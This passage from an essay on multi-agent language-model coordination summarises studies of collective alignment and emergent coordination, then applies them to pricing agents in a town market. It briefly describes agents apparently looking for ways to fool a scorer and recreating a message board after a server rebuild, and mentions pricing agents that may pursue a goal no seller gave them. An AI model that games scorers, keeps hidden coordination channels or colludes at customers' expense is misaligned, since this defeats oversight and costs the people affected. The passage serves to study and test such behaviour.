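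Agreement within a group is equally ambiguous. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* examines whether agents that reach a consensus have cooperated or have only amplified a bias in the model they share. It places agents on a square grid, where each responds to its nearest neighbours, and separates the neighbours' influence from the model's own bias. It also looks for the randomness setting at which the group is most sensitive to disturbance, and suggests that a human overseer could steer the group most effectively at that setting. Someone with worse intentions presumably could too, so sensitivity alone is weak evidence that the public can steer the group.

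Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, offers a way to test whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. In the main experiments, ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many of them there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total keeps overshooting, so they do better if some adjust while others hold still. One of the measures is

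$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's total error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess lies from an equal share of the target, and $I$ is again mutual information. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do, even added together. A negative score doesn't rule out coordination, because members that behave alike all get counted.

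Riedl then shuffles the records in two ways, by breaking the link between each agent and its guesses and by shifting the agents' guesses in time relative to one another. If the score is equally high in the shuffled records, it doesn't reflect coordination between particular agents. With plain instructions, the groups showed patterns over time but little coordination. Giving each agent a personality made their behaviour differ in stable ways. The agents complemented one another in pursuit of the target only when the instructions also told them to think about what the others might do.

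This is good evidence that a group can be more than the sum of its members. But the result depended on a change in the prompt, so the same models may not work as a unit under other instructions. The target number also came from the experiment. A group can be tightly coordinated while pursuing someone else's goal, so coordination alone would not show that the three pricing agents had a goal that no seller gave them.

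Outside the laboratory, the best candidate for persistence is the message board in the Hugging Face incident, because agents set up a new one after OpenAI rebuilt the server. But these agents ran on much the same models and still faced impossible tasks, so the new board could reflect their training and incentives rather than a group goal. An investigator would learn more by removing the impossible tasks and checking whether agents still looked for ways to fool the scorer.

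Experiments on a live market are slower, and customers lose money while they run. If the town changed one condition at a time and waited two months after each of three changes, customers would lose 900 during the search for a collective goal, whether or not one existed. The town can act on the shortfall in welfare in the meantime, and use the experiments to decide whether to replace the agents or change the conditions in which they compete.
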